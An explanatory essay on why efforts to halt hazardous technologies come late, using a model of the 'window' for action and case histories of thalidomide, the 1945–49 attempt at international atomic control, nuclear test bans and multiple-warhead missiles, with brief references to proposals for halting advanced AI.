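# Halting hazardous technologies in time: why the pressure comes late and how long the chance to act lasts

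## What it means to halt a technology in time

A halt is any decision that stops the development, production or use of a technology, temporarily or permanently. Since 1945, governments, companies and scientists have halted, or tried to halt, nuclear test explosions, ozone-destroying chemicals, landmines, human cloning and many other hazardous technologies. Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have also wanted to halt advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these efforts came late, because demands to stop a technology tend to grow with the visible damage. By then, people have built businesses, jobs and military plans around the technology, which makes stopping it far harder than it would have been a few years earlier.

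### Halts, moratoria and safety rules

In the loosest kind of halt, researchers or firms voluntarily agree to suspend an activity, and nobody can punish those who carry on. A national ban has the force of law but applies only within that country. A treaty can cover more countries, but it binds only those that join, and only from the date it takes legal effect, called its entry into force. Any of these can stop the activity at once or phase it out through scheduled cuts in production or use.

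A moratorium is a halt meant to last until a set date or until stated conditions hold. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) found the earlier literature "strikingly thin" and examined twelve moratoria on activities from commercial whaling to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They argue that some moratoria buy time to study and manage a risk, while others mark a position in a conflict over principle or help bargaining parties move towards a deal.

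Deciding when to end a moratorium is often difficult. When the Climate Overshoot Commission, an international panel, recommended a moratorium on large-scale geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), it set no end date. The moratorium would last until there was enough research to support an informed decision and an adequate framework to govern any intervention. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) defends the vagueness of these conditions because nobody can specify in advance how much knowledge will be enough. A critique in Just Security argues that moratoria are hard to undo, that people remember them as stricter than their terms, and that they may constrain only those who would have behaved responsibly anyway. Its example is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity. According to SRM360's *SRM bans and moratoria*, that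 decision only invited countries to consider a prohibition, exempted small field experiments and bound no one.

A safety rule lets people continue an activity if they comply, whereas a halt forbids the activity however carefully it is done. Airlines and nuclear reactors, for example, operate under layers of redundant safeguards, and Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts both among the better-managed risks of recent decades. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing development without stopping it, lies somewhere between safety rules and a halt.

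In practice, halting a technology overlaps with restricting or slowing it. The long AI moratorium in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would let narrow systems for biology and medicine keep running, and would permit more kinds of work as understanding improved. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes mechanisms, mostly controls on computing hardware, that could support either a global stop or limits on particular dangerous activities. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, likewise argues that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same monitoring infrastructure as halting it. An older example is drug law that forbids the sale of any medicine until a regulator has approved it, which is a halt by default that the regulator lifts one product at a time.

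### The window

The window is the period in which a halt is both politically possible and still able to prevent most of the harm. Let E be the moment when the evidence becomes strong enough to persuade the people who could order a halt. Let C be the last moment at which a halt would still prevent most of the harm with losses they would accept, and let D be the time institutions need to enforce a halt once those people are persuaded. The window runs from E to C, and a halt comes in time if D is shorter than C − E. If C falls before E, there is no window, however quickly institutions can act.

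E depends first on the harm itself, which can take decades to appear. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, yet still expected many thousands of Europeans to die of asbestos cancer in the half-century after 2001, because the exposures had already happened. E also depends on whether that type of harm has been seen before. A new engine that burns fuel emits pollutants whose effects chemists already know, so regulators can foresee the harm. Parson observes that when the causal mechanism is itself a new discovery, scientists sincerely disagree for a while, and firms with money at stake join the disagreement.

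C depends heavily on entrenchment, the build-up of users, investment, jobs and military plans that makes a technology hard to stop. Regulators tolerated millions of dirty cars before they began to clean them up, and by then the cars had defenders. Since 1980, the problem of knowing too little about a technology early on and having too little power over it later has been called the Collingridge dilemma. After the point of no return, any halt would either fail or require unacceptable sacrifices. Barnett classifies the ways governments might lose the option to restrain AI by how reversible they are. He rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, society's dependence on their products as difficult to reverse, and progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. He also warns that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return is near.

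D can be a matter of days for an agency that already has the legal authority, staff and technical competence to act, but may be years for one that has to wait for a new statute. Parson considers research comparatively easy to stop because public funders can withhold the money and the researchers mostly know one another. Politics can also speed up suddenly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws a lesson from the early atomic age that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals viable, though most of them fail.

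The notation is a simplification, because the three quantities are not independent. As a technology becomes entrenched, its defenders demand stronger proof before they will give it up, so E moves later while C does not change.

### Five dates

It helps to compare cases using the same five dates: the first credible warning, the first working demonstration, entrenchment, the decision to halt, and the date the rules took effect.

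The first working demonstration is the day the technology did what its makers intended, for example in a test explosion or a trial on patients. The decision to halt is made when those with the power to stop the activity, such as a parliament, a ministry or a company's management, resolve to do so. Rules are in force once they become binding, and a purely voluntary halt may never reach that stage. Documents usually establish all three dates, though people may disagree about what counts as working.

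The credible warning is much harder to date. The European Environment Agency asked the experts who wrote its case studies to identify the early warnings. Its preface gives 1974 for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but notes that some may see important clues before that. In hindsight, people treat a vague early remark as a warning if it turned out to be right, and overlook the warnings that came to nothing. Before new particle accelerators started up at Brookhaven, on Long Island, and at CERN, near Geneva, a few relevant experts thought the risk that a collision might destroy the Earth was serious enough to need formal assessment, while others thought the idea absurd. The research went ahead without disaster, but someone reading the arguments at the time would have had trouble telling that warning from a true one.

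A warning can reasonably be counted as credible if it named the technology and the harm, rested on evidence that a competent person at the time could check, and reached someone able to act. If a historian could defend another date for the warning, an honest account gives both dates.

Entrenchment has no specific date, and it is easy to reason circularly by calling a technology entrenched because an attempt to halt it failed. Researchers can avoid this by using measures from before the dispute over the halt, such as the technology's share of a firm's revenue, the numbers of employees and users, and how much armed forces rely on it, but they still have to choose a threshold.

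### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide without prescription in October 1957, under the name Contergan, and promoted it chiefly as harmless. Ruthenberg (2016), in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy*, traces this claim to a 1956 paper by company scientists, who had put mice in a cage hung on a spring and counted a halving of their movement as sleep. *The History of Thalidomide* quotes the paediatrician Widukind Lenz, who thought decades later that no journal should have printed the paper. The company did not have to convince any official, because West Germany lacked effective drug laws, as *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* notes. Trials on patients, which began in the spring of 1955, needed no formal application.

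The drug became entrenched within three years. By 1959, perhaps a million Germans took it every day. In 1960 it accounted for almost half of Grünenthal's turnover, and the company's workforce grew from 420 in 1954 to 1,300 in 1961. When doctors and pharmacists reported side effects and asked for a prescription requirement, the Grünenthal scientist Heinrich Mückter wrote in an internal document of April 1960 that "everything must be done to avoid prescription enforcement". A year later, the company itself applied for prescription status.

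Meanwhile, evidence of harm emerged slowly. The first known victim, the daughter of a Grünenthal employee who had given the drug to his pregnant wife, was born without ears on 25 December 1956, before the launch, but nobody made the connection. The drug harms the embryo only if the mother takes it between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, according to Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. The damage therefore came to light some eight months after the mother took the pill, which had done her little or no harm. German doctors described a new type of malformation in 1960. In 1961 a rise was noticed in many places, and Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, put the share of affected newborns in Hamburg at 0.17%, about one in 600, while other malformations had not become more common.

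Bad information caused further delay. In a memoir published by the US Food and Drug Administration, Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the agency, writes that a German investigator, H. Weicker, asked American clinics whether they had also seen such births. Almost none had. Grünenthal's correspondence had encouraged Weicker's mistaken impression that thalidomide was on sale in the United States, so Weicker concluded that the drug could not be the cause.

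Lenz first suspected thalidomide on 11 November 1961. He telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November according to Ruthenberg, or by the 16th according to Lenz's own 1992 lecture, reproduced in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*. He then argued with the company, health officials and experts for ten days. On 26 November the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* printed the suspicion, and the next day Grünenthal withdrew the drug. Lenz gave the press much of the credit for the withdrawal.

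The withdrawal came only twelve days after the warning, but it was far too late. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations, some 5,000 of them in Germany according to DW's *Thalidomide survivors still struggle 60 years on* (2021), and as many as four in ten of the severely affected babies died. Affected children were still being born after sales stopped, because women who had taken the pills in the last week of November 1961 gave birth as late as the following July. Ruthenberg reports more than 900 new victims registered in 1962. Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Italy and Japan kept selling the drug for months. In Sweden, where it had other brand names, reports of the withdrawal mentioned only Contergan, so doctors and patients did not realise that the reports concerned them. In the notation above, D was under a fortnight, but this made little difference because C had passed before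 E arrived.

That reading counts Lenz's telephone call as the first credible warning, but some people date it earlier. Fox News' *Key dates in history of thalidomide* reports that a gynaecologist warned Grünenthal of deformed babies as early as 1959. In a letter in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960, the physician Leslie Florence reported painful nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for some time. In the first half of 1961, the Australian doctor William McBride suspected that the drug caused birth defects, but accounts conflict on how the distributor's local staff reacted. Depending on which warning counts as the first, the delay was twelve days, eleven months or more than two years. Vargesson treats when Grünenthal knew as an open question. Lenz's call is the safest choice for the birth defects because it clearly meets all the conditions for a credible warning.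 Florence's letter also meets them, but for nerve damage. If the 1959 warning was as specific as the timeline suggests, Grünenthal had refused to act for more than two years before it responded quickly to Lenz.

The same letter of December 1960 was central to the American case. Kelsey had received the application to sell thalidomide in early September, a month into the job, because her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. US law already required makers to provide evidence of safety before sale, as FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* explains, and Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found the file deficient. Many of the doctors' reports seemed to her more like testimonials than studies. In early 1961 she came across Florence's letter. She reasoned that a drug that damaged adult nerves after a few months might also harm a foetus exposed to it for up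 to nine, and asked the American applicant, Merrell, for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had almost none, and pressed her to let the drug go on sale before Christmas, the best season for sedatives.

Kelsey had no proof that thalidomide deformed babies, and the news from Germany surprised her. Under the American rule she didn't need proof, because Merrell had to show that the drug was safe. In West Germany, critics had to prove that it was harmful, and the only proof that would satisfy everyone was a large number of deformed babies. Even a fast response can't begin until there is evidence of harm. A check before sale can stop a product without that evidence, so it is more valuable than a fast response when harms take a long time to appear.

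Such a check also delays drugs that turn out to be good. Merrell argued that suicide was much harder with thalidomide than with barbiturates, and Kelsey conceded that the argument had some merit. Doctors now use thalidomide, under strict controls, to treat multiple myeloma and complications of leprosy. But in 1960 it was one of several sleeping pills, and patients would have lost little by waiting for proper studies.

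The American check also let some of the drug through. Merrell had given it to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical trials, and about 20,000 patients took it, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA traced 17 affected births, and in about half of them the mother had got the drug abroad. Merrell's first warning, in December 1961, went only to the few dozen investigators named in its application. The FDA did not obtain the full list of doctors until 25 April 1962. It heard that the recall was complete on 20 July, almost eight months after Grünenthal's withdrawal in West Germany, so the United States was slower to withdraw the drug where it was already in use.

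The thalidomide affair was a warning shot for American politics, an event that makes a larger future danger vivid without being the catastrophe itself. The Senate had held hearings on drug law since 1959, at first mainly about prices and advertising, but reform had stalled. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* records that both houses passed the amendments unanimously on 2 October 1962 and that President Kennedy signed them on 10 October. Makers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and trial participants had to give informed consent. The amendments also closed a gap that could have undone Kelsey's work. Under the old law, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within sixty days, and Kelsey had heard that this had once happened because somebody forgot. Now no drug could go on sale until the agency approved it, however long that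 took.

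## 1945 to 1949: the failed attempt to put atomic weapons under international control

The FDA could hold back thalidomide because American law gave it power over every company that wanted to sell a drug in the country. In 1945 nobody had such power over governments that wanted atomic bombs. Scientists and officials in the United States, then the only country with the bomb, tried to create an international authority with that power. The American government formally proposed one to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

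### Warnings before Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the danger with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. He set out his argument in a memorandum for Roosevelt dated July 1944, a year before the first test explosion. Bohr expected an arms race after the war and wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about its project and open negotiations on control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written with AI in mind, that he did not specify who would inspect what or what would happen to existing weapons. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt came away from their meeting mainly with the idea that Bohr might be a security risk.

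In September 1944 two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, told the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing the basic science and setting up international inspections.

The most detailed early warning came on 11 June 1945 from seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because physicists abroad already knew the basic facts and a country as large as the Soviet Union was almost bound to have uranium somewhere. The scientists expected an arms race to begin in earnest no later than "the morning after our first demonstration". They estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome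 the American head start and eight or ten to draw level.

The Franck Report is remembered for opposing a surprise attack on Japan, but its advice on demonstrating the bomb depended on whether an agreement on international control was achievable. If it was, the United States should first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, because a country that had used such a weapon on a city without warning would struggle to persuade others that it wanted to abolish it. If no agreement was achievable, the United States should put off even a demonstration, since it would need another five or six years to build a substantial stockpile and had no reason to start the arms race early. Both assumptions counted against using the first bombs on Japan, but nobody in June 1945 could know which was right, and therefore whether to hold a demonstration. The scientists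 also conceded that news of the bomb might leak during a long silence and create distrust of its own.

The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Before Hiroshima, secrecy had kept almost everyone who might have worked on international control from knowing about the bomb. Stimson had raised the problem with President Truman in April, but officials were busy with the war against Japan and the settlement in Europe, and gave it little serious thought.

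Governments moved fast after Hiroshima. On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic weapons. They argued that the bomb was unprecedented in its destructive power, that no adequate defence existed, and that no country could keep a monopoly. In Moscow in December, the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created on 24 January 1946. Its task was to propose ways to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals, with safeguards against cheating.

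### How control was meant to work

The American plan began with five consultants to the State Department, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They worked for just over seven weeks under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, and reported to a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. The result, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

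The consultants, like most people, first looked for an inspection system that would enforce a ban on bombs, but they concluded that inspection alone could not work. A plant that produces fissionable material, meaning uranium or plutonium fit for a chain reaction, runs in much the same way whether its product is for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to establish what the owners intended. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of scientists and probably students. Few good scientists would want the job. An agency that only policed would also fall behind the technology, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that used a principle unknown to them.

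The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed forbidding nations to take the dangerous steps. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate the plants that made fissionable material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors under licence. Inspectors would not have to judge anyone's motives, because a national uranium mine would be a violation whatever its owners meant to do with the ore. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so controlling it would mean controlling the route to the bomb.

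The Authority could not defend its plants against the country in which they stood, so the consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs and time to respond. How much time depended on what the government seized. Turning material from a licensed power reactor into a small number of weapons might take two or three years. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the UN, estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but that one which seized a working production plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants would therefore have given every host country a shorter route to the bomb than it would have had alone. A seizure would also have given the other countries unmistakable warning,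 but this would have helped only if they were willing to act within the year.

The plan also had a technical flaw. The consultants hoped to "denature" the fuel for licensed power reactors by adding another isotope, a variant of the same element, to make it useless in a bomb. They admitted that a determined country might remove the added isotope. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, soon attacked the idea, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that such denaturing is not technically possible. Without it, the Authority would have had to supervise power reactors much more closely or run them itself. But the main safeguard, international ownership of the mines and production plants, did not depend on denaturing.

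The consultants were deliberately vague about the transition to international control. The Authority had to start with raw materials, because nothing else would be secure until it knew where the uranium was. The consultants left the date on which the United States would stop making bombs to negotiation. If the scheme collapsed halfway, the existing American plants would still be on American soil. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, Bush and Conant, estimated that revealing the technical facts needed for the first talks might save a well-equipped rival as much as one year of a five-year effort to build a bomb.

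### Baruch's terms and the Soviet answer

Truman chose Baruch, a financier, as the American representative largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch declined to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. In his 14 June speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the international authority but reduced its control over mining, and he added his own terms on punishment and timing.

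Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties for violators, with no right for any great power to veto them. The UN Charter allowed each of the five permanent members of the Security Council to block punishment, and Baruch argued that a violator might have its bomb before the debate was over. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war despite its veto. If they were unwilling to fight, a majority vote would not make them. Removing the veto thus added little to enforcement, while the Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted at the UN, had strong reason to refuse. Baruch had also told the American public that the provision was essential, which made it hard for him to give up.

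Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones only after the system of control was working and the penalties were in place. One of the first steps would be a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the arrangement as a hidden American veto. It came partly from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which had also put raw materials first and allowed the United States to go on making bombs in the meantime, but the report had left the sequence open to negotiation and Baruch made it a condition.

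Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to destroy its whole arsenal before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union had a secret programme. Historians doubt that Moscow expected the Americans to accept.

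The dispute over timing had no obvious compromise. Any order of steps would have left one side exposed for a while, and the information that would have reassured the Americans was also what their air force would have needed to bomb Soviet plants. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have told the Americans enough without the Soviet government seeing it as a threat to its existence.

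On 31 December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions amounted to a veto, since international control was pointless without the Soviet Union. Token debate continued into 1948, but the plan had no real chance of adoption by early 1947, according to OSTI's *international control*, part of the US Energy Department's history of the bomb programme.

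### How long the monopoly would last

The case for hurrying depended on how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Groves was confident that it would take a long time. He believed the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium ore and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to exploit it quickly. As late as 1948 he wrote that it lacked the precision industry for such a project, and compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would most probably last until 1956. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which had to cover a range of opinion, expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years.

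The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima, so Bush, Conant and the Chicago scientists had been roughly right. They had reasoned from what foreign physicists already knew, which they could judge well, while Groves had reasoned from Soviet industry and ore, about which the American government knew very little. His confidence also made him careless. He supported the publication, on 12 August 1945, of an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked, because he believed it would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, and the account helped the Soviet programme in early 1946.

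A government that expects to keep its monopoly for decades has little to lose by holding out for ideal terms, and it sees an agreement as giving away an asset. On the four-year estimate, about three years were left when Baruch spoke. In that time governments would have had to agree on a charter and ratify it, and the new Authority would have had to recruit staff, survey the world's uranium and take over the mines. The consultants expected the scheme to take years to become fully effective. Even a prompt agreement might have been only partly in operation by August 1949.

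A more accurate estimate would not necessarily have helped the supporters of control, however, because a short deadline can make people readier to attack as well as readier to negotiate. Several American generals and columnists wanted to stop the Soviet programme by force while the United States still had a monopoly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell agreed for a time, and according to a member of one audience he argued that America should attack before it was too late. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that overconfidence in the American lead may have weakened support for such a war, and that reliable news of Soviet progress might have strengthened it. The United States was poorly equipped to fight one in any case, since it had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and its planners had great difficulty choosing targets.

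### A lost chance, or none

Those who think the United States wasted a real chance can point to several avoidable errors. Roosevelt ignored Bohr. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman avoided telling Stalin clearly about the bomb. He then gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, who knew little about the subject and toughened the terms. The State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal version only as a basis for discussion, never as an official offer, so nobody can say that Stalin rejected the best terms available. By the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

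The opposing view is that Stalin would have rejected any terms. He made Soviet atomic policy himself. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race, and would not allow foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Soviet documents also support this view. The introduction to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. But the historian David Holloway explains in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that most of these documents date from the last three months of 1946. By then Washington had stopped expecting an agreement too, so the documents are weak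 evidence of how Stalin would have answered a better offer a year earlier.

The disagreement is partly about which moment to judge. Stalin committed fully to building a bomb only after the bombing of Hiroshima, so that commitment can't by itself explain why an approach in 1944 would have failed. But a Soviet bomb project existed before Hiroshima, and Soviet spies had been gathering information on the American one since 1943, so Stalin would have learned less from Bohr's plan than Bohr supposed. The plan might have earned some trust on atomic matters, but that trust might not have survived the two countries' quarrels over Poland, Romania and Germany, which soon followed.

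Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the attempt had enough separate causes of failure that it would have failed even without one or two of them. Clearer policy and better-informed officials would probably not have saved the plan. Success would have needed a very different world, for example one in which Stalin died in the autumn of 1945 and more accommodating successors took over, or one in which the United States and the Soviet Union were equally strong.

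They acknowledge the limits of this reading. It rests on a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They worked mostly from other historians' books, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and found much less research on the Soviet side than on the American. That gap weakens the argument that no terms would have worked, which depends mainly on a judgement about Stalin. The judgement is convincing for the Baruch Plan and anything offered after it, probable for the months between the autumn of 1945 and the spring of 1946, and little more than a guess for 1944.

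### When the window closed

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 is one candidate for when the chance to act ended. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, chooses that date because negotiations over the terms ended and the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. But those negotiations had lacked substance for more than two years by then, and a halt would still have been useful after the test. The number of bombs in the world grew from fewer than 200 in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959. An agreement in 1949 could still have prevented most of that build-up, but no government was willing to make one.

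The vote of December 1946 also came too late to mark the end of the chance for international control, since both governments had stopped trying months before. If that chance ever existed, it ended at about the time of Baruch's speech, ten months after Hiroshima.

There is a good argument that the chance to act never existed. The bombing of Hiroshima gave presidents, diplomats and the public the evidence they needed to take control seriously, but it also persuaded Stalin to build a bomb. In the earlier notation, E and C fell in the same month. The proof of thalidomide's danger came after the damage, whereas the proof here was itself an act of war, from which the Soviet Union learned what it lacked. That is the strongest argument for the Franck Report's proposal to demonstrate the bomb on a barren island, although Stalin might well have learned the same lesson from a demonstration.

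Entrenchment also came surprisingly early, with the American armed forces relying on atomic weapons before they had many. In January 1946, when the United States had about seven bombs, one group of military planners assumed it had 196. As American troops went home from Europe, the bomb was replacing them as the way to counter a Soviet invasion. Of the five dates, the warning, Bohr's memorandum of July 1944, came a year before the first working demonstration, and entrenchment came about six months after the demonstration. There was no decision to halt, and there were no rules.

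Stopping the Manhattan Project in 1944 would have been hard to defend, because its scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Talking to the Soviet Union while the work went on would have been easier to defend, though it carried risks, including the loss of bargaining power and, later, the chance that Moscow would learn how few bombs there were. But Acheson's committee estimated that the first technical disclosures would shorten the American lead by a year at most, and the government itself published useful information in its account of the project. The risks of talking were worth taking for a small chance of avoiding the arms race, and they were lowest before Hiroshima.

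## 1954 to 1975: nuclear tests, multiple warheads and biological weapons

The Soviet government turned down foreign inspectors in 1946 and resisted them for most of the next forty years. The arms talks that followed the Baruch Plan therefore depended on what each side could observe from outside the other's borders. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion in the open air from thousands of kilometres away, but they cannot count the warheads inside a missile, and a laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccine. Between 1954 and 1975 governments tried to ban nuclear tests, missiles with multiple warheads, and biological weapons. They agreed to ban some tests and all biological weapons, but not the missiles, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban.

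### Fallout and the first moratorium

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The designers expected an explosive force of about six megatons, equal to six million tons of TNT, but it reached fifteen. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. A month after the explosion India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement", under which the nuclear powers would stop testing while they negotiated disarmament.

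Nehru was asking for much less than Baruch had. Governments would keep their bombs and plants. They would not have to let inspectors in, because a large explosion in the air scatters debris that drifts across borders. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet test that way in 1949. A ban on atmospheric tests was therefore already practical to check in 1954, and it would have come before the test series that produced most of the fallout. But Britain had not yet tested a hydrogen bomb, and American and Soviet laboratories had come to rely on tests to improve their designs before most people had heard of fallout.

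Public alarm grew with the size of the explosions, as ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) recounts. Official talks began in 1955, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and made little progress for three years. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened new negotiations in Geneva, and each began a moratorium on testing, without a treaty or any inspection.

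The negotiations soon stalled over verification. Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes American officials pressing for inspection arrangements while Moscow wanted to agree on the treaty first and discuss verification afterwards. The technical difficulty was identifying underground tests. Buried explosions and earthquakes both send seismic waves through rock, and distant instruments could not reliably tell a small explosion from a small earthquake. The Americans wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders regarded such teams as spies.

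Meanwhile the moratorium weakened. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. France, which had no part in the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the talks stalled until Eisenhower left office. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a new series of tests that included a 50-megaton explosion, the largest ever. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have begun preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

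The moratorium had stopped tests by three countries for almost three years. Herzog and Parson think it helped bring about the 1963 treaty, because it signalled cooperation and showed that stopping was practical. American generals drew a different lesson from how it ended, and in 1969 they used that lesson to argue against another moratorium.

### Ten days in Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 left both President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanting an agreement. Their stated positions on a complete test ban were close. The Soviet Union offered to allow two or three inspections a year, and the United States reduced its demand to seven. But they had not agreed how the inspectors would work, and Kennedy needed two-thirds of a sceptical Senate to approve any treaty.

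In April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev later accepted. According to the Arms Control Association, on 2 July he withdrew his offer of inspections but said that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water was feasible because it would avoid the issue of inspections. The talks opened on 15 July and ended in agreement on 25 July. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October.

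The idea behind this quick agreement was several years old. Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one again in September 1961. Khrushchev refused both times. By the summer of 1963 he had completed his large test series and been through the Cuban crisis, and he no longer insisted on a complete ban.

Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for on-site inspections, as JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, because each side could detect the other's banned tests from a distance. It also let the weapons laboratories continue their work, since designers could largely do without the atmospheric tests that frightened the public. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up a vigorous underground programme.

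The treaty made underground explosions "a routine event", in the words of the National Security Archive, and more than two-thirds of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place after it. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), by a participant in later test talks, lists the superpowers, Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan among the countries that tested underground. France and China stayed out of the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, gives the treaty some credit for slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests cost much more than atmospheric ones.

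A complete ban took another 33 years to negotiate. The Soviet Union announced a moratorium in 1991, and France and the United States followed in 1992. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several have refused. Herzog and Parson find that national moratoria have stopped most testing even without a binding rule.

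Kennedy and Macmillan were right to accept the partial test ban in 1963. Five years of talks had failed to settle the question of inspections, and holding out for a complete ban would have meant more fallout every year with no assurance of a better treaty. Supporters of a complete ban could fairly complain that the treaty removed the fallout that had driven public protest. But the greater mistake was to wait so long for a partial ban, when the Bravo test had made the danger clear nine years earlier.

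### A missile with several warheads

The first intercontinental missiles carried one warhead each, but by the early 1960s engineers could fit several. *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), from a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, distinguishes a cluster of warheads that fall together on one target from the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), whose warheads can hit widely separated targets. After the main rockets of a MIRV missile burn out, its front section adjusts its course, releases a warhead, then adjusts again and releases the next.

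MIRVs made a surprise attack look more rewarding. Suppose a warhead has a 60% chance of destroying a missile in its underground silo. An attacker with single-warhead missiles destroys an average of 0.6 enemy missiles for each one it fires, so it disarms itself faster than its opponent. If each missile carries three warheads aimed at three silos, the average rises to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Once that number exceeds one, each side has a reason to fire first in a crisis and to fear that the other will. *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) traces this argument to a 1962 report by scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, six years before the first flight test.

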